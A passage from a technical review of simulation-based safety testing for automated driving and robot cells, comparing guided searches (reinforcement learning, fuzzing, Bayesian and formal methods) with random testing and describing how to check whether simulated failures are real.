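In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, their reinforcement learner for testing driving software, found violations of more safety requirements than random search or existing guided methods. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment and traced the advantage over random search to a software setting.

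The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. It had to complete three routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. The tester controlled a car in front, a pedestrian and the weather through 17 small actions, such as opening the throttle slightly. The six requirements included staying in the lane, avoiding collisions and reaching the destination in time. Giamattei and colleagues ran 20 four-hour searches for each method on each route, twice as many as the original study.

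The published code had a switch, at first undocumented, that determined how the program recognised a collision. With the switch in its default position, the program counted a collision during random search only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In most real collisions, the simulator's sensors registered the impact while the calculated distance was still slightly above zero, so the program ignored them. When MORLOT was running, the program set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor registered an impact, so it counted the same collisions that it ignored during random search.

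The table gives the average number of violations per search.

| Route | MORLOT | Random search, default setting | Random search, sensors on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the default setting, the results matched those of the original study. With the sensors on, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Random search recorded no collisions with the car in front in 60 searches under the default setting, which was a warning sign. With the sensors on, it averaged 9.2 per search on the left turn. A tester can catch this kind of error by scripting one obvious crash and passing it through the recording code of every method in the comparison.

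The replication also explains why MORLOT learned so little. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. MORLOT described a situation by 19 numbers, most of them continuous, so it hardly ever had past results for the exact situation it was in. It also pursued whichever remaining violation currently gave the highest reward. Once it had found the easy violations, this was usually a collision with a fixed object such as a road sign. Signs stand close to the road, so the reward for being near one was always high, but none of the 60 searches produced such a collision.

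Giamattei and colleagues then built a learner aimed only at causing collisions with the car in front and replaced the table with a neural network (a deep Q-network), which can apply experience from one situation to similar ones. It caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road (p = 0.004) and the right turn (p = 0.003), but significantly fewer on the left turn (p = 0.002). Plain Q-learning with the same single aim did no better than random search on any route. The better algorithm therefore made guidance worthwhile on two of the three routes, a weaker result than the paper's claim that the new learner "outperforms random testing".

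Although there were twice as many collisions, they did not reveal a second flaw. On every route, the driving software failed when the car in front stopped partly in its lane.

### Scores that lead away from failures

The learner did worse than random search on the left turn because of its reward. It received 1 divided by the distance to the test car at each step, and 1,000,000 for a collision. Collisions were too rare for it to learn much from the large reward, so it learned to steer towards the test car, just as rewarding closeness had led the worker to hover near the mobile robot. On this route, steering towards the test car seldom caused a crash. Under random search, most actions did not affect the front car at all, and the small steering movements to the left and right tended to cancel out. The car therefore drove nearly straight on, hit an obstacle where the bend began, and blocked the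 lane.

Combining several aims in one score can do more damage. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the driving software InterFuser against two related requirements, avoiding collisions and completing the route. They compared random search with two learners, one that added the two rewards with fixed, equal weights and one that trained with many weightings so that it could change the balance between the aims. Each method produced 100 scenarios on each of six roads.

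| Method | Collisions in 600 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Random search | 19 |
| Learner with fixed weights | 0 |
| Learner with varying weights | 77 |

Keeping the car from finishing its route was much easier for the fixed-weight learner than causing a collision. On one road, it kept the car from finishing in 99 of 100 scenarios but caused no collisions. A tester looking for collisions would have done better with unguided search.

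The better learner's lead also came from only three of the six roads. On the first road it caused 25 collisions against 3 for random search, but on the third it caused 2 against 6. On the fifth, which was mainly intersections, neither method caused any, and on the sixth each caused one. The 600 scenarios also appear to exclude the learners' training runs.

The zero probably reflects that particular pair of rewards rather than a problem with fixed weights in general. In an extended version of the work with five requirements, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of learner in the number of collisions, and both clearly outperformed random search in a pilot study.

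Noise can mislead a search even when the score is well designed. Suppose 100 harmless behaviours all have a true risk score of 0.5, but random variation in the simulator adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 measured scores will typically be about 0.75. A behaviour with a true score of 0.7 is far more dangerous, but it will usually rank below that harmless one, and a search that refines its best run so far will refine the wrong one. *CADAQUES* (Bravo-Abad, 2026) reports this effect in a search for a critical temperature in physics using noisy simulations. Methods that concentrated on the best result so far sometimes got stuck on peaks caused only by noise. A schedule that explored with rough simulations requiring little compute, then refined with compute-intensive ones, had smaller errors than one that used compute-intensive simulations throughout.

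A simple remedy is to repeat the top few runs before building on them. Averaging four repeats halves the typical error compared with a single run, but it uses runs that could have gone to random search for new behaviours.

### Fast, simple methods against slow, elaborate ones

Fuzz testing means feeding a program many altered inputs until something goes wrong. Researchers have adapted it to agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the input is usually the starting situation. MDPFuzz, an early method of this kind, used a statistical model of earlier runs to measure how new each situation was, and steered the search towards newer ones. Mazouni and colleagues later replicated it and extended the tests to more tasks. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the replication, simpler rules often found more crashes than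 the original guidance, and found them faster.

Kang and colleagues therefore used an updated version of MDPFuzz in their own comparison of five fuzzing methods and random testing. Each method had 12 hours and five seeds on each of three tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and driving in CARLA. To exclude impossible situations, they counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent could handle the same situation.

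| Method | Walker: tests run | Walker: share that crashed | Walker: crashes | Driving: crashes | Driving: kinds of crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 1.81% | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 359,301 | 3.32% | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 5.56% | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1.04% | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1.14% | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
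| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 1.32% | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing came second on both the walker and MountainCar. On MountainCar it found 5,731 crashes, compared with 5,861 for MDPFuzz. The slower methods spent much of their time on work besides running the simulator. G-Model generates its tests with a diffusion model, CureFuzz trains a network to recognise novelty, and SeqDivFuzz compares each test with earlier ones while it is still running. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discarded starting situations so readily that they ran out before the 12 hours were up.

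Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes more important as tasks become more complex, because QDFuzz overtook random testing on the driving task. The driving results vary too much to give this conclusion much support. Over five searches each, the standard deviation was 55% of the average for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz. An approximate t-test on the printed figures gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the difference between MDPFuzz and random testing, and QDFuzz's lead over random testing could easily be due to chance. The driving agent also failed in 6.6% of random tests, more often than the agents in the other two tasks, so the experiment does not show how guidance would perform on a complex system that rarely fails.

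Kang and colleagues grouped driving crashes by how the vehicle moved. MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds, while random testing found three times as many kinds as MDPFuzz from about half as many crashes. On the walker, random testing found 15.8 kinds of failure on average, close to the 16.4 found by QDFuzz, which is designed to find varied failures. The methods also found crashes from almost entirely different starting situations. Splitting 12 hours between two quite different methods may therefore be better than spending them all on one.

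### How long a search may spend choosing

A guided method finds more failures per hour than random testing only if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than it raises the time per run. On the walker, QDFuzz's tests were 3.1 times as likely as random ones to crash the agent, but random testing ran 3.4 times as many tests, so QDFuzz found 9% fewer crashes.

When the simulator is slow, guidance does not have to raise the hit rate as much to be worthwhile. On the walker, a random test took about a tenth of a second and a QDFuzz test about a third, so QDFuzz had to more than triple the hit rate to find failures as quickly as random testing. On the driving task, a random test took 18 seconds and a QDFuzz test about 20, so QDFuzz had to raise the hit rate by only 9%.

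The comparison should also include time spent before the search. Suppose a tester has 24 hours, each simulation takes a minute and 1% of random runs are unsafe. Random search will find about 14 unsafe runs. Suppose a guided method doubles the hit rate but takes 10% longer per run. It will find about 20 unsafe runs if training takes 6 of the 24 hours, but only about 13 if training takes 12.

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2016), Marcel Böhme and Soumya Paul derived a general limit on how long a systematic test may take. Their model divides all possible inputs into k groups, and every input in a group has the same outcome. An ideal systematic method tests each group exactly once, in random order. Random testing often draws from the same group again, but each systematic test takes c times as long as a random one. The aim is to test groups that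 together contain a share x of all inputs.

1. The systematic method needs x·k tests on average, which take c·x·k units of time.
2. After n random tests, the average share of inputs in groups still untested is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, where pᵢ is the share of inputs in group i.
3. No term in this sum can exceed 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718, so the untested share is at most k/(e·n).
4. Random testing therefore reaches the target after at most k/(e·(1 − x)) tests, each taking one unit of time.

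Random testing is faster on average whenever c is larger than 1/(e·x·(1 − x)), regardless of the number of groups. For x = 90%, this limit is 4.1.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 groups, a random test takes one second and the target is 90%. Random testing needs at most 3,679 seconds, or about 61 minutes. The systematic method needs 900 tests. At five seconds each, they take 75 minutes, so random testing is faster. At three seconds each, they take 45 minutes, and which method is faster depends on the sizes of the groups. If all the groups are equally large, random testing takes about 38 minutes and is still faster.

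For a target of 99%, the limit rises to 37 because random tests increasingly fall in groups that have already been tested. A slow method is therefore easier to justify when the tester is looking for the last rare failures than at the start of testing.

A risk-guided search can do better or worse than this ideal method. With a good score, it can reach an unsafe group before trying most of the others, but a poor score can bring it back to the same group many times. The limit is therefore a warning about overhead, not a prediction for a particular search. To assess a particular search, the tester needs to measure the time spent simulating and the time spent choosing runs separately. Bravo-Abad's software does this by counting both against the same budget.

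### What one carmaker asked for

For *From Research to Practice*, published in May 2026, researchers worked with 21 practitioners at a large carmaker. The practitioners listed 12 open questions about testing automated driving, and colleagues rated each question from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, both at 4.4, were about end-to-end systems, in which one neural network handles everything from camera images to steering. They were how such a design changes the way a company should test and how to argue that the testing is complete. The question of whether the simulations are credible came next, at 4.2.

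The researchers then selected 16 studies that might help with the first question, all of which generate critical scenarios that could expose more failures. Eight mainly use search under constraints, four use reinforcement learning, two use generative models and two disturb the inputs to the driving software. For the question about completeness, only one of the 159 papers their search returned was relevant, so the company had very little research to help it decide when it had tested enough.

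Plain random runs are more useful than guided ones for that decision, because they put an upper limit on the failure rate. The 16 studies also include MORLOT, whose advantage over random search disappeared in the replication. A company choosing a method from the literature should at least check how the random baseline was built and measured.

The practitioners said that searching for situations in which two versions of a driving system behave differently could support regression testing, which checks that an update has not made anything worse. Repeated use also helps to justify guidance, because a company that tests every new version can spread the work of writing and checking a score over many searches.

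### A pilot before the main search

A short random pilot tells the tester more about a particular system than an average over other people's systems. With a budget of 500 runs, it could work as follows:

1. Run 100 random simulations, without repeats if the possible behaviours form a short list. Record the outcome, the risk score and the time of each run.
2. Repeat the five runs with the highest scores. If their scores change noticeably, the main search must allow for noise by repeating its best runs.
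3. Check that the scores vary between safe runs, and improve the score first if they do not.
4. Count the unsafe runs, sort them into types and divide the remaining 400 runs according to the table.

| Unsafe runs in the pilot | What this suggests | Remaining 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Failures are common | All random, unless the aim is to find the most severe case |
| 1 to 9 | Either method could do better | 200 random, 200 guided |
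| None | The failure rate is probably below 3% | 100 random, 300 guided |

The thresholds are rules of thumb chosen to fit the experiments above. They would have worked well at Huck's three stations if every known unsafe sequence is unsafe at all speeds and hand positions. The gearbox station without a curtain would have had about a 95% chance of falling in the first row, the one with a curtain a 97% chance of the second, and the workstation with the start button an 88% chance of the third. If only half of the speeds and positions were dangerous, the gearbox station without a curtain would usually fall in the second row instead. That mistake would do little harm, since half of the remaining runs would still be random.

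Even when the pilot finds nothing, some of the later runs should be random. If the guided search settles on a harmless contact, the random runs may still find the real danger. Together with the pilot, they also bring the total to 200 random runs, which put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate if all of them are safe. If it is feasible to model the whole cell formally, the two-layer analysis by Huck and colleagues is an alternative to using all 300 guided runs for tree search.

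The pilot runs can usually be reused as the initial data for Bayesian optimisation or as the first population of an evolutionary search. If the simulator is so slow that the budget is only 50 runs, the initial set of a Bayesian search, perhaps ten runs spread over the space, has to serve as the pilot. If a reinforcement learner has a budget of 20,000 runs, a pilot of 1,000 uses only 5% of them and can detect much rarer failures.

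In the middle row, the tester can divide the 400 runs into blocks of 100, alternate between the methods and compare how many new types of failure each finds per hour. A difference of three types to two is not a reason to drop either method, because it could easily be chance. If one method finds only repeats in two blocks, the remaining runs should go to the other if it is still finding new types. Böhme and Paul proposed a similar strategy for software, which starts with random testing and switches to the systematic method once that is expected to find more errors per unit of time.

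## Checking that a failure found in simulation is real

Each of these searches produces a list of runs that broke the safety rule. Some of these violations will be due to a fault in the simulator, an error in the recording code or an unfair test, and engineers who try to fix them by changing the system under test will waste their time. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort, so that only a few failures need a physical test.

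### Replaying the run

A tester should first replay each unsafe run with the inputs and seed from its log. If the unsafe behaviour disappears, the test is flaky, meaning it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing has changed. The seed fixes only the random numbers the simulator generates, so rounding errors, the order in which parallel processes finish, or small delays in passing images to the driving software can still change the result.

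Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often repeated runs of the same test give different results. They generated tests at random for five combinations of simulator and driving software and ran each test ten times, with fixed seeds wherever the simulator allowed it. A test is "soft flaky" if its score varies between runs and "hard flaky" if the pass/fail verdict also changes. Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 metres from other vehicles, and five runs of a test give minimum distances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.4 metres. The score varies by 0.8 metres, and the test is hard flaky because the car breaks the rule in only two of the five runs.

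The table gives the share of hard-flaky tests under each rule. It covers 1,000 tests per combination, except for TransFuser, which had 100.

| Simulator and driving software | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
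| BeamNG, built-in driver, in traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, alone on one lane | 1% | – | – | – |

The last two rows have the same simulator and the same driver, so the difference between them comes from the test. A car alone on a single-lane road behaved almost identically every time, while in a town with other traffic most verdicts on lane-keeping were unstable. Scores varied noticeably in 4% to 98% of tests, depending on the combination and the rule. (The paper's introduction gives 68% as the upper end, but its table supports 98%.)

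Later measurements also differ widely. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) attributes the CARLA result to causes such as simulator bugs and the rendering engine. Preliminary experiments for *SimFusion* also used CARLA but showed no substantial flakiness. Testers therefore have to measure the flakiness rate on their own setup.

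One replay is rarely enough to confirm a failure. When Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on Pylot, the vehicle came too close to another in 19 tests when each was run once, and in 66 when each was run ten times. They also counted 64 hard-flaky tests for this rule, meaning tests that passed in some runs and failed in others. If both counts come from the same tests, as the figures suggest, only two tests failed all ten times. Tests that could fail did so in about three runs out of ten on average (19/66). At that rate, a single replay misses the failure about 70% of the time, and a tester needs nine replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

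Researchers trained classifiers to predict from one run whether a test is flaky, then replayed only the tests predicted to be flaky. With Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000, although the lowest scores found were somewhat higher.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its tests flaky and dropped them from its dataset. Discarding flaky tests probably loses real failures. When Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA, only one showed something physically impossible: the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. In nine others, the car hit another vehicle on some runs and narrowly missed it on the rest, which is what a marginal weakness would look like. They also kept eight tests in which the car suddenly began spinning, and blamed an unstable controller.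 That explanation seems too confident, since a fault in the simulated physics could look the same on video.

Sometimes the system being tested behaves randomly. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tested an industrial lift dispatcher in a deterministic simulator. The dispatcher assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm, so the same passengers could get different lifts in different runs. If a failure occurs in three runs out of ten, that rate is a property of the dispatcher, and the report should include it. If the variation comes from the timing of processes on the test computer, the rate doesn't describe the system being tested.

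Valle and colleagues also made failures easier to reproduce by removing parts of a failing test step by step, using batches of 30 runs to check that the same kind of failure still occurred. For the lifts, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. For a small mobile robot, the faster version of the method produced tests with a median reproduction rate of 100% on two of three circuits and over 80% on the third. Shortening probably helps because random variation has less time to change the course of a run. However, the method is slow, and shortening one test with batches of 50 runs could take more than 24 hours.

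### Auditing the label

A failure that recurs on every replay may still have the wrong label, because an error in the recording code will recur each time too. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran DriveFuzz 1,000 times on the driving software Autoware. DriveFuzz keeps altering driving scenarios until the software breaks a rule. It flagged 169 runs as failures. A manual audit found that 13 of these had been recorded with the wrong combination of labels, and marked 19 as uncertain. If the two groups do not overlap, 19% of the flagged runs were mislabelled or uncertain. The 13 were not necessarily false alarms, since a run recorded as both a collision and a red-light violation might have involved only one of the two.

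Of the 169 runs, 150 had the red-light label and 23 had the collision label, so an error in the red-light rule alone could have affected nearly the whole list.

The published audit covers only the flagged runs, not the other 831, so it does not estimate how many failures the tool missed. A tool can miss many failures, as the collision switch in the MORLOT comparison showed. A tester should also check some of the unflagged runs, starting with those that have the highest risk scores.

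For each run in the audit, the tester can watch the video and check the safety rule again using the logged positions, then compare the result with the simulator's collision sensor. If there are too many runs to check, a random sample is enough. If all the labels in a sample of 60 are correct, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 5% on the error rate.

### Asking whether the system could have avoided it

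A correctly labelled collision may still have been unavoidable, like the four truck collisions that required harder braking than the truck could manage. *Dynasto* builds this check into the search itself. Its simulated motorway has two lanes and one other car, and only valid and unique failures count. Validity depends on a safe distance that the other car must respect, based on an international standard for motorway test scenarios, ISO 34502. A collision is invalid if, at any time before it, the other car

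- cut in closer than the safe distance,
- braked in front of the system under test while closer than the safe distance, or
- accelerated behind it in the same lane.

Let v_F be the speed of the following car and v_L the speed of the car in front. The safe distance within a lane is

d = (v_F² − v_L²)/(2a) + v_F·τ + 5 metres

where a is the braking deceleration of both cars, 5 m/s², and τ is the reaction time, 0.2 seconds. If the system under test drives at 25 m/s and the other car cuts in at 20 m/s, the first term is 225/10 = 22.5 metres and the second is 5 metres, so the safe distance is 32.5 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 35 metres is valid, and one after a cut-in at 30 metres is not.

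The result depends heavily on the reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the safe distance is only 10 metres when both cars drive at 25 m/s. With one second, which is closer to a human driver's reaction time, it would be 30 metres, and many "valid" failures would become invalid. *Dynasto* bases its choice of 0.2 seconds on an expected reaction time of about 0.1 seconds for automated vehicles, a figure it takes from a market-research article. In another respect the rules are too strict, because they cover the whole run up to the collision. One close cut-in early on therefore disqualifies a later, unrelated collision.

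Each search had a budget of 4,000 evaluations. *Dynasto* used 3,000 of them to train a reinforcement learner to drive the other car. In the remaining 1,000, a genetic algorithm varied the starting positions and speeds while the other car repeated actions that had already caused failures. This produced 60% to 70% more valid failures than using all 4,000 evaluations on the same learner, although one comparison in the paper reports a gain of about 78% for one of the two driving systems. An older learner, rewarded for every collision, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that could not react to the system under test. When valid and invalid collisions earn the same reward, the search is not steered towards the valid ones, which are harder to cause.

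### Running the scenario in a second simulator

Replaying a failure in a second simulator can expose a physics error that replays in the first cannot, because two independent programs are unlikely to share the same bug. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes an earlier framework, digital siblings, which generates tests on two simulators and prioritises those with the same outcome on both.

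A failure that appears in two simulators is good evidence of a real one, but disagreement between them is harder to interpret, especially when one is much simpler. *SimFusion* compared fast simulators, which give the driving software the true positions of all obstacles, with detailed ones that simulate sensors and vehicle physics. It tested two driving systems over 592 scenarios, and the two kinds of simulator gave the same verdict in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching verdicts were for safe runs, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

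According to the printed figures, the detailed simulator confirmed 6.5% of the fast simulator's failures for Autoware Mini and 9.3% for FrenetiX. The fast simulator detected 11.3% and 25.4% of the detailed simulator's failures, respectively. These percentages fit the agreement rates only if the two systems are swapped, and they imply that false alarms outnumbered missed failures, contrary to the text. The overlap is small on any reading, and a tester who kept only the failures common to both simulators would have discarded about three-quarters or more of those in the detailed one.

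*SimFusion* therefore uses the fast simulator to save time and the detailed one to decide whether a failure is real. It trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on a scenario, and runs the scenario in the fast simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80%. In the same search time, it found an average of 156 confirmed failures, compared with 74 for a search that used only the detailed simulator, and it needed 31% fewer detailed runs.

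Much of that gain seems to come simply from using both simulators. The search still did well when it chose between them at random, and the classifier improved on that by only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, this implies about 36 failures per search with random choice, 44 with the classifier and 16 with the detailed simulator alone.

The fast simulator brings these savings but misses some failures that the detailed one finds. When the researchers reran a sample of passing scenarios from the fast simulator in the detailed one, 20% failed in the emergency-braking tests and 16% in the FrenetiX tests. A pass in the fast simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety.

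### Why a guided search runs into simulator faults

Random search triggers a simulator fault only as often as the fault occurs in the search space, but a guided search returns to it. If a bug lets two cars overlap or throws one off the road, the run gets a very high risk score, and the search then tries variations of that run. Suppose 1% of scenarios trigger such a bug and another 1% expose a real weakness. In 500 random runs, about five will show each. A guided search that finds the bug first may use its next 200 runs on variations of it and report 200 collisions. Flaky tests cause the same problem, because a search that runs each scenario once will build on a collision that may never happen again.

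In one extreme case from the *SimFusion* experiments, where a slower car cuts in, six searches guided only by the fast simulator made 3,675 runs and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each. The figures do not show whether the fast simulator led the searches to false failures or was unable to reproduce the real ones.

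The best remedy is to move the checks into the search, so that the search never builds on a false failure. *Dynasto* does this through its reward, which gives 30 points for a valid collision and a penalty for one that followed an unsafe manoeuvre by the other car. With other algorithms, testers can repeat the top few scenarios of each round, as they would when scores are noisy, and also run them in the detailed simulator. An automatic check of every run can also flag any object that moves farther in one time step than its speed allows, or any two solid objects that overlap without a recorded impact.

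Once the tester knows what triggers a simulator fault, the safest response is to repair the simulator. Excluding the trigger from the search space, as a tester might do with impossible orders of work in a robot cell, is quicker but may also exclude a real hazard. A narrow exclusion reduces this risk. If simulated cars fall through the road on one bridge, for example, it is better to exclude that bridge than all bridges.

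### Testing on a physical vehicle

Simulators can share simplifications, such as clean camera images, so even agreement between two of them does not prove that a failure is real. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in a simulated copy. One driving system was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other detected obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and planned a path round them.

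They also tried two intermediate setups. In the first, the real car moves around the room, but its driving system receives only simulated sensor data. In the second, mixed reality, the system receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

| Driving system and test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
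|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the obstacles on straight stretches of the same track, neither system failed in any setup. In the tests above, simulation produced five failures that did not occur in reality and did not reproduce any of the seven real failures. The simulated car also travelled 30% farther than the real one at the same throttle and turned left in a much tighter circle. But even with the real car's movements, the camera system failed when the obstacles stood at a bend, so the images were the larger problem.

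Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all four rows, which is not very surprising because most of what the sensors recorded was real. The method still needs the vehicle and the track, but the car can hit a virtual obstacle without damage, so a tester can safely repeat a dangerous scenario. In a robot cell, a tester can similarly repeat a dangerous contact safely by using a force gauge in place of the worker's hand.

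The experiments used a model car, two tracks and three to eight runs per setup, so the percentages will not carry over to full-size vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that their simulator's images were not fully realistic, which may have widened the gap between simulation and reality, though they expect industrial simulators to have similar problems to a different degree. The results still show that, on the same track, a simulation can report false failures for one driving system and miss real ones for another. Testers with access to a track should therefore try some scenarios that were safe in simulation as well as those that failed.

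### Grouping failures by cause

The failures that remain are real as far as the tester can tell, but a hundred of them may come from one hazard. The simplest way to group them is by symptom, with collisions in one group and lane departures in another, but this can mislead in two ways.

Failures with the same symptom can have different causes. Cao and colleagues took 30 of the DriveFuzz failures and had language models write variants that were meant to keep the original cause. Of the 180 variants they reviewed by hand, 94 broke at least one rule, but only 65 clearly did so for the original reason. Another 34 were borderline, and the other 81 did not preserve the cause.

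Different symptoms can also share a cause. When the obstacles were at a bend, the physical model car with the depth sensor hit an obstacle twice and left its lane twice. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the obstacles' true positions, all eight runs succeeded. Both kinds of failure therefore came from poor obstacle detection, although grouping the failures by symptom would have made them look like two problems.

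Grouping failures by their sequence of events comes closer to the cause. *Dynasto* turns each run into a sequence of codes, for example a cut-in, two steps with no event, two steps of braking and a collision. The distance between two runs is the number of codes one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The researchers watched examples from the roughly 12 patterns found for each driving system. The main patterns fell into two categories, unsafe sideways movements and failure to brake for a car ahead, so the number of patterns may still overstate the number of flaws.

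How failures are grouped also depends on the clustering algorithm. In Valle and colleagues' tests of the small mobile robot, the common k-means algorithm split failures that varied by only about 5 centimetres into three groups, while a Gaussian mixture model put them all in one.

An automatic grouping is a starting point, which engineers can check by changing the suspected cause and replaying every failure in the group. Suppose a group contains 100 collisions and the suspected cause is a delay in braking. If 95 of them disappear when the engineers shorten the delay, those 95 belong to one hazard and the other five need a separate explanation. Flaky failures need to be replayed several times each, because a single safe run may be chance. The engineers should also replay the failures in other groups with the shorter delay, because some of those may disappear too.

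## Hazards that the search leaves undiscovered

Once engineers have checked and grouped the failures, they know which hazards the search found, but not how many it missed. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what a tester can conclude when the budget runs out without a violation. Most guided searches provide no basis for a conclusion, because they gain speed by sampling some parts of the search space heavily and neglecting others.

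A hazard can escape a search for several reasons:

- **The tester cannot perform the necessary action.** A simulated worker who can walk, bend and reach but not kneel will never find a crushing point near the floor.
- **The dangerous sequence is too long.** At the workstation with the start button, a worker might place the part, start the robot and then reach for the part without stopping the robot. This takes twelve actions, so a search limited to ten cannot find it.
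- **The simulation leaves out a condition.** The sensors in the ACAS X study had no noise, so no search could have found a near collision caused by a sensor error.
- **The search never tried the dangerous behaviour,** although it could have.

More runs help only if the search could produce the dangerous behaviour. If the search excludes an action, run length or condition that the behaviour requires, the chance of finding it is zero, whether the search makes 500 runs or five million. Similarly, when a random search finds no failures, the resulting upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the scenarios that the search could have run.

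A dangerous event can also occur in a run and go unnoticed because no safety rule covers it. Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, therefore search for unusual behaviour instead of rule violations. Their simulators output a sequence of modes for each run, such as the grid cells a moving object passes through. The method assumes that inputs with the same mode sequence lie close together, and skips any input that lies between earlier ones with the same sequence. In one navigation problem, it found more than 136 sequences on average in 5,000 runs, while random sampling found fewer than half as many in 100,000. This result was unusually good, since over 16 such problems the better version of the method was on average about six times as fast as random sampling. An engineer still has to examine the rare sequences and decide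 whether any are dangerous.

### Listing the dangerous sequences with a formal model

To measure what a simulation-only search misses, an analyst needs another way of finding dangerous behaviours. Huck and colleagues provided one with their two-layer analysis. The first layer is a formal model simple enough to explore completely, and the second is the usual simulator. At the workstation with the start button, the analysis has five steps:

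1. **Model the worker.** The automaton of feasible work sequences gets two more variables, which record whether the worker is in the scanner's zone and whether the worker is reaching into the robot's workspace.
2. **Model the robot.** The robot is idle, working normally, or working with the scanner's safety stop switched off. The worker's buttons switch between these modes. In normal mode, a safety stop can occur while the worker is in the scanner's zone.
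3. **Model the safety rule.** A third automaton has two locations, "safe" and "collision". It moves to "collision" if the robot is active while the worker is reaching into its workspace.
4. **Compute every sequence that can reach a collision.**
5. **Simulate only those sequences,** at various walking speeds and hand positions, and apply the original safety rule.

The fourth step uses an algorithm from supervisory control theory, a theory for designing controllers. Given a model and a set of desired states, the algorithm removes all behaviour that cannot lead to one of those states. Huck and colleagues entered the collisions as the desired states, so the algorithm left the complete set of routes to a collision. A model checker, the more usual tool for formal verification, would have returned one example at a time. The calculation took no more than a second, whereas 500 simulations took about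 half an hour.

In the fifth step, the simulator receives only the worker's actions. Suppose the formal model produces the sequence "start robot, approach robot, robot stops, enter workspace". If the simulator replayed all four events in order, the robot would always stop in time. Without "robot stops" in the input, the simulated scanner and brakes determine when the robot stops.

The formal model is designed to overestimate danger. It has no contact forces, so it treats every contact as too hard, and it divides the room into large areas. It also has no clock, so the safety stop may come at any time after the worker enters the zone, including too late. These choices put some harmless sequences on the list, and simulating them takes extra time. Leaving a dangerous sequence off the list would be worse, because nobody would simulate it.

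### What each method missed

Huck gave the two-layer analysis the same 500 runs and ten seeds as random search and tree search, and it found significantly more unsafe sequences than either at all three stations. The counts below come from his thesis and combine the results of all the searches. A false alarm is a sequence that the formal model listed but no simulation confirmed as unsafe. A missed alarm is an unsafe sequence that random or tree search found but the formal model did not list.

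| Station | Feasible sequences | On the formal list | Confirmed | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start button | 17,441 | 22 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Gearbox, no safeguards | 366 | 83 | 45 | 38 | 11 |
| Gearbox, light curtain | 366 | 83 | 13 | 70 | 0 |

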